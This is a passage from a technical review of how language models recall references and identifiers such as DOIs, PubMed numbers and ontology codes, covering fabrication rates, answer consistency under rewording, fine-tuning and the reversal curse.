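quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model with 8 billion parameters should score about 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout, while one with 405 billion should score about 0.81 and 0.35. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of works on the topic.

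The formula explains about 60 percent of the variation in quality, so individual models can differ widely from it. It is also only a correlation. The number of works on a topic is a stand-in for what the training data contained, and larger models may also have had better data. Still, even the best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, showed the same weakness, scoring 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

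The papers that larger models recalled correctly also tended to have fewer citations. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

Very small models repeated author names, which could make indirect queries unreliable. In 236 references, Qwen3 8B gave only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Such a model might name the same author for an invented title in every session, and its consistent answers would then be mistaken for knowledge of a real paper.

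Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, examined citation counts more directly. GPT-4.1 suggested five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, and a manual check in Google Scholar found that 81 of the 100 existed. Among those 81, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the generated details resembled the true ones (the correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75). For papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations, the details were almost verbatim.

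Niimi also scored every reference as 0 (invented), 1 (partly wrong) or 2 (fully correct). Highly cited references averaged 1.245 and less-cited ones 0.725. An invented paper has no citations, so it must fall into the less-cited group, which weakens the comparison. Without the 19 invented papers, that group's average rises to about 1.16, and most of the gap disappears. A better test of whether the model makes fewer errors about highly cited papers would start from a list of real papers and ask the model about each, much as Hier and colleagues did with Gene Ontology terms.

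Comparing topics avoids this circularity. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health. According to Naser's summary of their results, the model invented 6 percent of its citations on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29 percent on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

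A simpler test is to repeat the original request and see which references come back. Naser ran prompts three times on ten models. References that a model produced in at least two runs matched a real publication 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for those that appeared once. Fame also affects this test because famous papers are the most likely to recur, so keeping only repeated references would tend to discard real but obscure work.

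Naser's figures may also be too favourable. Some prompts gave the models a list of candidate papers, and a paper copied from such a list would be real and likely to recur. Naser does not state whether the repetition figures exclude these citations. The overall totals probably include them, because 41.7 percent of all citations failed verification, which is lower than the rates for prompts that relied on memory (55.0 percent for "seminal" papers and 74.1 percent for "recent" ones).

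### Asking for the DOI or the PubMed number

Models often fail to produce the identifiers of real papers, which limits the value of identifiers as a subject for indirect queries, even though two sessions would hardly ever invent the same one. In *ArxEval* (2025), models such as Llama 3 generated titles and DOIs in response to 265 mixed-up titles. On average only 17.75 percent of the DOIs were valid, and none belonged to the title that the model had written with it. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for the DOIs of 50 publications left 38 blank and got the other 12 wrong. Eight of the 12 did not resolve, and four led to other records.

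Chen and colleagues report a much better result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When they asked it for 15 references at a time, they counted 53.5 percent of its DOIs as correct, but only 40.2 percent of the titles and 13.1 percent of the author lists. It would be odd for a model to learn an arbitrary code better than a title, so the higher DOI score may come from how the team checked references. If a reference contained a DOI, they looked that up first and compared the other fields with the record they found. A DOI that belonged to an unrelated paper could then have counted as correct while the title counted as wrong.

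Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by searching for the title and checking the identifier against it. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the missing reference. The prompt asked for the title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or a PubMed identifier, which is the number assigned to an article in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The models could not search the web.

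Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent had a title that the team could not find in any of four indexes. Another 30.9 percent named a real paper with at least one identifier that led to it. In 12.0 percent the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, and in the remaining 1.7 percent the model declined to answer. So 28 percent of the responses that named a real paper had no working identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an article on orthodontics.

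The invented references look like confabulations rather than errors copied from the training data. In 50 of the passages, the reference the team removed was a published fake. The models rarely reproduced those fakes, and the references they invented were generally new.

The team's results for authors pose a problem for the indirect query of Agrawal and colleagues. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1 percent and the year in 95.8 percent, but the author list was right in only 51.7 percent. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, in 76.6 and 77.6 percent of responses. But Sonnet gave the right authors for those papers only 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for Opus. If Sonnet makes up different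 co-authors in each session, a test based on complete author lists would cast doubt on many real papers.

A good indirect query needs a detail that a model has usually learned if it has learned the title, but could not easily guess. Journals and years are usually learned with the title but are too easy to guess, since a model can often infer a likely journal from the topic. Identifiers are nearly impossible to guess, but models frequently haven't learned them. The first author may be a reasonable compromise. Topaz and colleagues did not test this. They ran their prompts repeatedly but report only how often the answers were accurate, not how often they agreed with one another.

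Some recent models decline to answer when they might otherwise invent a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1 percent of its responses, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and it had the lowest overall rate of invention, at 10.2 percent. But 21.3 percent of the references it did give were invented, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined, invented 13.0 percent. Opus 4.8's willingness to answer was therefore not a dependable sign that the paper existed.

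## Do answers stay the same when the question is reworded?

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the question is reworded. Rewording hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, because the model gains about as many correct answers as it loses. The instability shows only when a tester compares the answers question by question. When models are asked for a term's ontology code, their answers vary most for terms that seldom appear on the web alongside their code, and they usually get those codes wrong.

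Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind, ParaRel, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 paraphrases for 38 relations, each a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which applied the method to more languages, gives the example of "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The tester replaces X with a person's name and checks whether the model predicts the same place in both sentences. Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, though consistency varied greatly between relations.

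Those models predate ChatGPT, and the test was narrower than an open question. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, the models could choose only from a fixed set of candidates for each relation, which makes two guesses more likely to agree by chance. The example also shows that true paraphrases are hard to write, since people sometimes say they are "originally from" a town other than their birthplace.

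### Similar accuracy, different answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely and checked the paraphrases more strictly. They drew questions at random from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They tested 13 models, the newest from 2025. Four were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine were open Llama and Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters.

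GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt suggested a way to reword the question, such as reordering the clauses, using synonyms or adopting a formal or casual tone. The team discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each implied the other. On GSM8K, this left an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automated checks on 92 to 98 percent of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

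The researchers used deterministic decoding (temperature 0), so a different answer results from the wording and not from random sampling. For the factual questions, four of the 13 models also judged the answers, labelling each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three of the four judges agreed.

Accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and always within 7.3. Individual answers were much less stable. The label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings for up to 23 percent of questions. For one model, 47 percent of the sets of wordings produced at least two different labels.

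| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common label | Questions whose label changed | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

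GPT-4.1's gains and losses from rewording nearly cancel out on SimpleQA. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got 383 right in the original wording. When each question was graded by its most common label across the original and the paraphrases, about 43 of these were no longer correct, but about 44 others became correct, for a total of 384. Roughly 50 more questions moved between a wrong answer and no attempt, which does not affect accuracy.

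Very small models had the highest rates of conflict, and GPT-4.1 was far more consistent. All the rates are approximate. For example, the share of GPT-4.1's SimpleQA sets with conflicting labels is 30 percent in the paper's main table, but a breakdown in the appendix implies 39 percent.

Faghih and colleagues point out that rewording questions turns many wrong answers into right ones, as well as right answers into wrong ones. This suggests that memorization doesn't fully explain how models answer benchmark questions. If models were only reproducing memorized answers to test questions seen in training, as is commonly suspected, rewording should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

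For identifiers, the main weakness of these figures is that two different wrong answers receive the same label. GPT-4.1-mini seems unusually consistent on SimpleQA, where only 6.9 percent of its labels changed, but it got about 80 percent of the questions wrong and may have given a different wrong answer each time. Only 2.6 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's labels changed, because it declined to answer 96 percent of the questions. On GSM8K, the researchers also compared the numbers that the models gave. This raised the measured chance that two randomly chosen wordings disagree from 23 to 42 percent for Qwen3 0.6B, but only from 8 to 10 percent for GPT-4.1. In a test with CVE numbers, comparing labels would hide disagreements between wrong answers, which are the evidence that the model is guessing.

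Some of the instability may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. The team repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. This raised agreement with human reviewers from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent. The share of changed labels fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7 to 13.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. Flawed paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of strong models' small instability in school mathematics, but hardly any of the instability of weaker models.

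Larger models were generally more consistent. Qwen3 models also became more consistent, averaged over the four benchmarks, when they reasoned at length before answering. But the larger versions became less consistent on factual recall. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the share of changed labels from 15.0 to 20.5 percent for the model with 32 billion parameters, and the models with 8 and 14 billion also got worse. This is likely because a model can work out a mathematics problem afresh from any wording, but can't use reasoning to produce an arbitrary fact that it hasn't learned.

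### Right at least once, right every time

Faghih and colleagues summarise the effect of wording with two bounds on accuracy. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. Over N questions, the bounds are

A_any = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

A_strict = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

A_any is the share of questions the model gets right on at least one wording, and A_strict is the share it gets right on every wording. Accuracy on the original wording lies between them.

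| Model and benchmark | Right on every wording | Right on the original | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 35.7% | 63.0% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered a quarter of the questions correctly under every wording tested and never answered about half of them correctly. For the remaining quarter, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording. A benchmark that asks each question once would mark some of that last group correct, depending largely on which wording it happened to use.

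The researchers interpret A_any as latent knowledge, meaning facts that the model has learned but does not always produce. They reason that an open question has so many possible answers that a model would almost never guess the right one by luck. Whether that is true depends on the question. If a guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, and nine wordings lead to nine independent guesses, at least one will be right 37 percent of the time. The argument is stronger for Gene Ontology codes, because nine random picks from the roughly 43,000 codes would include the right one only about 0.02 percent of the time.

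Both bounds also depend on how many paraphrases the tester writes. Adding a paraphrase can only raise A_any or lower A_strict, if it changes them at all. The gap therefore tends to widen with more paraphrases, even for the same model, so gaps from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of paraphrases.

Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't directly use A_any, because they can't tell which of several conflicting answers is right. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover some of this knowledge by having the model write its own paraphrases before it answered. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models got more questions right. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4 to 41.8 percent correct with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent correct, but most of the change came from guessing when it would previously have abstained, and its wrong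 answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5, under harsher conditions. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors, rewarding it when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered wrongly. They tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly, then counted how many it got wrong on a single paraphrase and how many on at least one of five.

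Of the TruthfulQA questions GPT-5 first answered correctly, it failed to answer 6.2 percent correctly when they were paraphrased once, and 14.6 percent in at least one of five paraphrases. The corresponding figures were 41.7 and 54.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and 48.0 and 87.0 percent for the small Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5 did worse on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, where its figures were 9.9 and 26.0 percent. Because the test includes only questions the model first answered correctly, it misses cases where rewording corrects a wrong answer, and it counts a lucky guess that isn't repeated as a failure. The test also relied on a language model to judge whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning.

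Even so, GPT-5 lost fewer correct answers to rewording than GPT-4.1 did, even though Yu and colleagues tested it on paraphrases designed to cause errors. The bounds above imply that GPT-4.1 failed on at least one wording for 23 percent of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly in the original form. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different numbers of paraphrases and different judges.

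### Which ontology codes had models learned?

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) ran the closest equivalent test for identifiers in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*. They first measured how many codes four models could recall. Each prompt, run at temperature 0, gave a term's name, such as "kidney development", and asked for only its code. The codes came from the Gene Ontology, ICD-10, the animal anatomy vocabulary Uberon and the general knowledge base Wikidata.

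| Collection | Terms tested | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 37.5% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 1.3% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The fourth model, Pythia 12B, stayed below 1 percent on every collection. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions date from June 2023, so the absolute figures are out of date and the differences between collections are more informative. Part of ICD-10's lead may come from its structure, since a model that can identify a disease's chapter can also give the first letter of its code.

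The team's explanation is that some terms appeared with their codes more often in the training data. To estimate how often, they searched Google for pages that contain both a term's name and its code. Such pages were most common for ICD-10, followed by the Gene Ontology, and much less common for Wikidata and Uberon. Within ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, they sorted the terms into 50 groups by number of pages and compared accuracy across the groups. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. In some of the most frequent groups, GPT-4 got every Gene Ontology code right.

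These correlations are so high partly because averaging over a group smooths out the differences between individual terms, so a correlation of 0.98 between groups doesn't mean that page counts predict nearly every answer. Web pages are only a stand-in for the training text, which OpenAI and Google have not published. Pythia allowed a partial check because its training data included material from PubMed. The number of PubMed documents containing both the name and the code of a Gene Ontology term had a correlation of 0.87 with Pythia's accuracy. For Uberon, 15,494 of the 15,543 codes do not appear in PubMed, and Pythia got none right.

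When the models had not learned a code, they often gave one they had also given for other terms. GPT-4 produced only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms. Pythia produced 30 for all of Uberon, so it used each one for more than 500 terms on average. These repeated codes are a problem for consistency tests because a model may give the same one under several wordings without having learned it for that term.

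Most of GPT-4's wrong answers for the Gene Ontology were real codes for other terms, whose names often shared words with the right one. GPT-4 had apparently learned roughly where in the vocabulary some codes belong, but not which term each one identifies. Checking whether each code exists would have caught only 7.6 percent of the Gene Ontology errors, compared with about 30 percent of the errors in ICD-10.

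### How much do the codes vary?

Bombieri and colleagues then tested whether a model gives the same code each time. They used 1,000 terms from the Gene Ontology and 1,000 from ICD-10, taking 20 from every frequency group, and left out GPT-4 to save money. In the first test, they sent the same prompt ten times at temperature 0. In the second, they sent it at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. In the third, they asked in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish at temperature 0, keeping the term in English.

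They scored each term by its prediction invariance,

PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of prompts and U is the number of different answers. PI is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if they are all different.

If five prompts produce two different answers, PI is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The score is the same whether the answers split four to one or three to two, although the first split favours one code much more clearly. The score also depends on the number of prompts. Two different answers give 0.75 with five languages but 0.9 with eleven temperatures, so equal scores on the two tests do not mean the same thing.

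The table shows the rank correlation between the average PI of each frequency group and its accuracy.

| Model | Gene Ontology, temperature | Gene Ontology, language | ICD-10, temperature | ICD-10, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When the prompt was repeated at temperature 0, the consistency score (PI) did not correlate with accuracy for any model. Even a guess tends to come back unchanged at that setting, so PI was close to 1 for both common and rare terms and varied too little to track accuracy. For the rarest Gene Ontology terms, GPT-3.5 gave the same codes almost every time, and none were correct.

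In every comparison, varying the temperature gave a correlation at least as high as varying the language did, perhaps because eleven prompts allow finer distinctions than five. Bombieri and colleagues suggest another reason for Pythia's results. Pythia was trained mostly on English text, so it may have had trouble with the foreign-language prompts and not with the code.

They conclude that steady answers can serve as evidence that a model has memorised a code correctly. Their results support this for groups of terms, but less clearly for a single code. Frequent terms get steadier and more accurate answers, so average PI and average accuracy would rise together even if PI didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones among equally common terms. Judging a single code requires knowing how often codes with a PI of 1 are right, which a correlation between group averages doesn't show.

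### Rewording questions about the Human Phenotype Ontology

More recent studies, of models from 2024 or earlier, have used the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of about 19,000 signs and symptoms of disease. Each has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Hier and colleagues tested models on all the terms and found that GPT-4o got 8.8 percent of the codes right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3 percent, about half their rates for the Gene Ontology terms. As with the Gene Ontology, the models almost never gave the right code for a term that no one had used to annotate a disease.

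About a third of HPO codes begin with three zeros, and these were markedly easier for models than other codes, even after the researchers allowed for how often people had used them. Hier and colleagues attribute the effect to the way models split numbers into tokens. Whatever the cause, a model that has learned to start with three zeros has only four digits left to recall.

In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the codes of 100 HPO terms with five differently worded prompts, and it got 10, 6, 8, 7 and 6 percent right. They describe these results as comparable, but similar accuracy does not show that the model knew the same codes each time, as the benchmarks of Faghih and colleagues show. The model could have got anywhere from 0 to 6 terms right under all five wordings, and from 10 to 37 right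 under at least one.

The same study offers better evidence on whether an occasional correct answer reflects some knowledge. Before training the model further, the researchers asked it for each code 50 times with random sampling. They identified the terms for which the model's deterministic answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. They then trained it on 800 HPO terms with their codes, for 20 passes through the full set.

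On average, the model took 2.9 passes to learn the codes it had occasionally produced and 11.4 to learn those it had never produced. By the end it had learned 98.4 percent of the first group and 69.7 percent of the second. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for how often each code appears in medical articles and disease annotations, which matters because common codes are easier to learn. At any given pass, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code from the first group as one from the second. An occasional right answer therefore seems to reflect a weak association more often than luck, which supports interpreting A_any as latent knowledge, at least for codes.

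### What fine-tuning could and could not teach

Further training of this kind, known as fine-tuning, raised the model's accuracy on the 800 HPO codes from 1.1 to 71.9 percent. The paper describes the higher figure as cumulative, so it may include codes that the model learned and then lost. *From Memorization to Generalization* reports much smaller gains with the same model and nearly identical settings. After training on 600 terms from each vocabulary, the model reached 21.2 percent for HPO and 43.7 percent for the Gene Ontology. The two studies selected their terms differently, but their results differ so much that neither reliably predicts what fine-tuning would achieve with other terms.

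In both studies, training a model on some codes hardly helped it with the rest. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi withheld 401 Gene Ontology terms from training. The model initially got 378 of them wrong, and it got only 22 of those right at any point during training. Of the 44 Gene Ontology codes in the whole sample that it initially got right, it got 24 wrong at least once during training, mostly codes withheld from training. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, the model gained correct answers for 1.2 percent of the withheld Gene Ontology codes and lost them for 1.3 percent.

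Gene symbols were the exception, since a model can partly work them out from the genes' names. After training, the model gave the right symbol for a further 8.2 percent of the withheld genes, but it got 4.3 percent wrong that it had previously got right.

Recall also depended on the direction of the question. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave the right code for 33.3 percent of the Gene Ontology terms, but the right term for only 17.0 percent of the codes. For HPO, the corresponding figures were 8.8 percent and zero. The forward step of a round-trip test starts from the identifier, so it relies on the direction in which these models were weaker.

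The researchers in both 2026 studies trained the model on five wordings of every question. An older experiment suggests why varied wording matters. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the names and codes of 17,066 HPO terms, using a single sentence pattern. The model got more than 99 percent of the codes right when tested with that pattern, but did poorly on the same terms when the prompt was shortened to "HPO ID of" followed by the term.

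Small changes to the term had a similar effect. A single mistyped letter cut accuracy to 10.2 percent, and a synonym that was not in the training text cut it to 11.2 percent. A second model, which had also seen half of each term's synonyms in training, got 92.7 percent right when tested on the other half. The first model had learned the codes, so it failed because the wording was unfamiliar.

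## What else can make two answers differ?

The Llama 2 model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned had learned thousands of ontology codes, but it often gave wrong ones when the prompt changed. Someone who saw only its conflicting answers might have concluded that it had never learned the codes. Answers can also differ because of random sampling, or because the question has more than one right answer. A model may have learned an identifier but be unable to recall it. It may also have learned the association in only one direction, or be able to use it in only one kind of task.

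A tester can often tell these explanations apart by changing one thing about the question at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the identifier | Try all the changes below | The answers stay scattered and wrong |
| It learned the identifier but can't recall it | Supply the text that usually precedes the identifier, or let the model reason first | The right identifier appears |
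| It learned one direction only | Start from the identifier instead of the record, or the reverse | One direction works repeatedly and the other fails |
| It can use the association in only one kind of task | Keep the direction but change the format, for example from an open question to a blank to fill | One format works repeatedly and the other fails |
| The description fits several records | Add a detail that only one record has | The answers converge, and the earlier ones all fitted the original description |

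A round trip changes both the direction and the task between its two steps, so a mismatch doesn't show which change caused it.

### Learned but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't produce. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the article mentions Oasis first, a "direct" question asks for the club and a "reverse" question asks for the band.

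Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and another model graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The researchers then defined two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that recreate the fact's original setting. One prompt gives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, for the model to continue. The other gives the same text but replaces the last sentence with a question.
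- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse, without the article's text.

The team always measured encoding without "thinking", their term for letting a model reason before it answers, but measured knowledge both with and without it.

The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. Among models designed to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

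These results make inconsistency weaker evidence that a model lacks a fact. If a model has encoded 97 of 100 facts but knows only 70 of them without thinking, it fails on 30, of which only about 3 are missing from its memory. A tester who assumed after each failure that the model had never learned the fact would be wrong nine times out of ten. The failures in this study include repeated wrong answers as well as inconsistent ones, so the ratio may differ for inconsistent answers alone.

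The gap between encoding and knowledge comes partly from the definitions, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two prompts but knows it only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each prompt or question, independently of the others, it would encode 99 percent of the facts but know only 66 percent, even though all six were equally hard. The size of the gap therefore doesn't prove that ordinary questions are much harder than prompts with the original text. A model can still fail a question about a fact it gives correctly elsewhere.

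Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, because the facts they tested need no chain of deductions. The much higher recovery rate for encoded facts supports this. Thinking also raised the share of correct answers when a model answered the same question repeatedly. This seems to conflict with Faghih and colleagues, who found that larger Qwen3 models became less consistent on short factual questions when they reasoned. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 models had stored fewer of the facts, so reasoning produced more varied guesses, but neither study tested this.

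Model size also matters. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 percent in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent in the one with 27 billion. A very small model that gives conflicting answers is much more likely than a large one to have never stored the fact.

### Does this apply to arbitrary codes?

Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts. Codes appear in text much less often than the terms they identify. Hier and colleagues searched PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers, for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and their identifiers. A term appeared 30,903 times on average, but its identifier appeared only 1.1 times. For the Gene Ontology terms they tested, the averages were 3,962 and 9.9. A model may therefore have seen a lot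 of text about a symptom but almost none that contains its code.

The models failed on nearly all the codes that biologists had never used for annotation, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the models were asked only one short question about each term, so the results can't show directly whether they lacked the codes or merely had trouble recalling them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's fine-tuning experiment suggests that both occur, since their model learned codes much faster if it had occasionally produced them before training than if it had never produced them.

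A tester could adapt the encoding test to identifiers by giving a model the sentence or table row that precedes a code in a published source and letting it continue. In the Wikipedia version, Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but 100 words about a band might still help a model infer where it played. A model can't infer an arbitrary code from the preceding text unless that text includes neighbouring codes from a sorted list, so the right code would be strong evidence of retrieval. A wrong code would prove less, because the model might have learned the right one from a different passage.

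No one seems to have published such a test for CVE numbers, DOIs or ontology codes, so the 95 to 98 percent figure is a poor guide to how many identifiers a current model has stored.

### From identifier to record and back

A model can learn that A is B and still be unable to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so the facts could not have been in the original training data. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

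When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model named the right person for 96.7 percent of prompts containing the description. When the sentences gave the name first, it never did, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name. Adding other facts in both orders to the training text did not help, nor did using larger models.

The cause probably lies in how these models learn. Let c be an identifier and r its record. Text that gives the identifier first trains the model to predict r from c, which raises p(r | c). The backward step of a round trip depends on p(c | r). Bayes' rule connects the two:

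p(c | r) = p(r | c) × p(c) / p(r)

A system that stored one coherent probability distribution over all texts would have to follow this rule. But a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and that training doesn't force its predictions in the two directions to agree. If the prompt contains "A is B", the model can easily answer a question about B.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. This result is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. GPT-4 may also have declined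 some questions to protect people's privacy, though older Llama models that weren't trained to do this showed the same difference.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A" even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. Most identifiers are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order in the training text.

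The easier direction should therefore depend on which item usually comes first. *From Memorization to Generalization* suggests that biomedical papers usually give a term before its code, which would explain why models are better at giving the code for a term than the term for a code. The same pattern appeared with gene symbols. GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 95.3 percent of protein names but the right name for only 59.7 percent of symbols.

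The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because an answer had to match the official name exactly. A model that answered "nephrogenesis" for GO:0001822 would be marked wrong, although it had clearly recognised the code.

The GitHub advisory for the Jenkins flaw, by contrast, begins with its CVE number. With text in that order, the reversal curse alone should make it easier to write a record from a number than to name the number from a record. Abdullah and colleagues found the opposite with ChatGPT, which did far better in the backward step.

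However, many web pages repeat the identifier, so they provide both orders. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) found in *Library-Like Behavior In Language Models is Enhanced by Self-Referencing Causal Cycles* that sequences that recur in the training text can help a model recall what came earlier. If a page gives a CVE number in its heading and again below the description, the model is also trained to predict the number from the description. A tester therefore can't infer from the heading alone which direction is easier for the model.

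Some training methods can reduce the reversal curse, but possibly by creating a second association. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary training with two methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero, although the model had seen many other facts in both directions. On invented celebrities, the two fill-in methods raised accuracy to 86.4 and 45.0 percent. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

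The models' internal activations for each fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive relationship between them. This suggests that the models had stored each fact separately from its reverse, though the classifier could have missed a more complex relationship. If identifiers work the same way, a correct answer in one direction is weak evidence that the model has learned the other.

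### Recognising an answer it cannot produce

Newer models still have some trouble with reversed facts. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74 percent when they were reversed. But when the questions were multiple-choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

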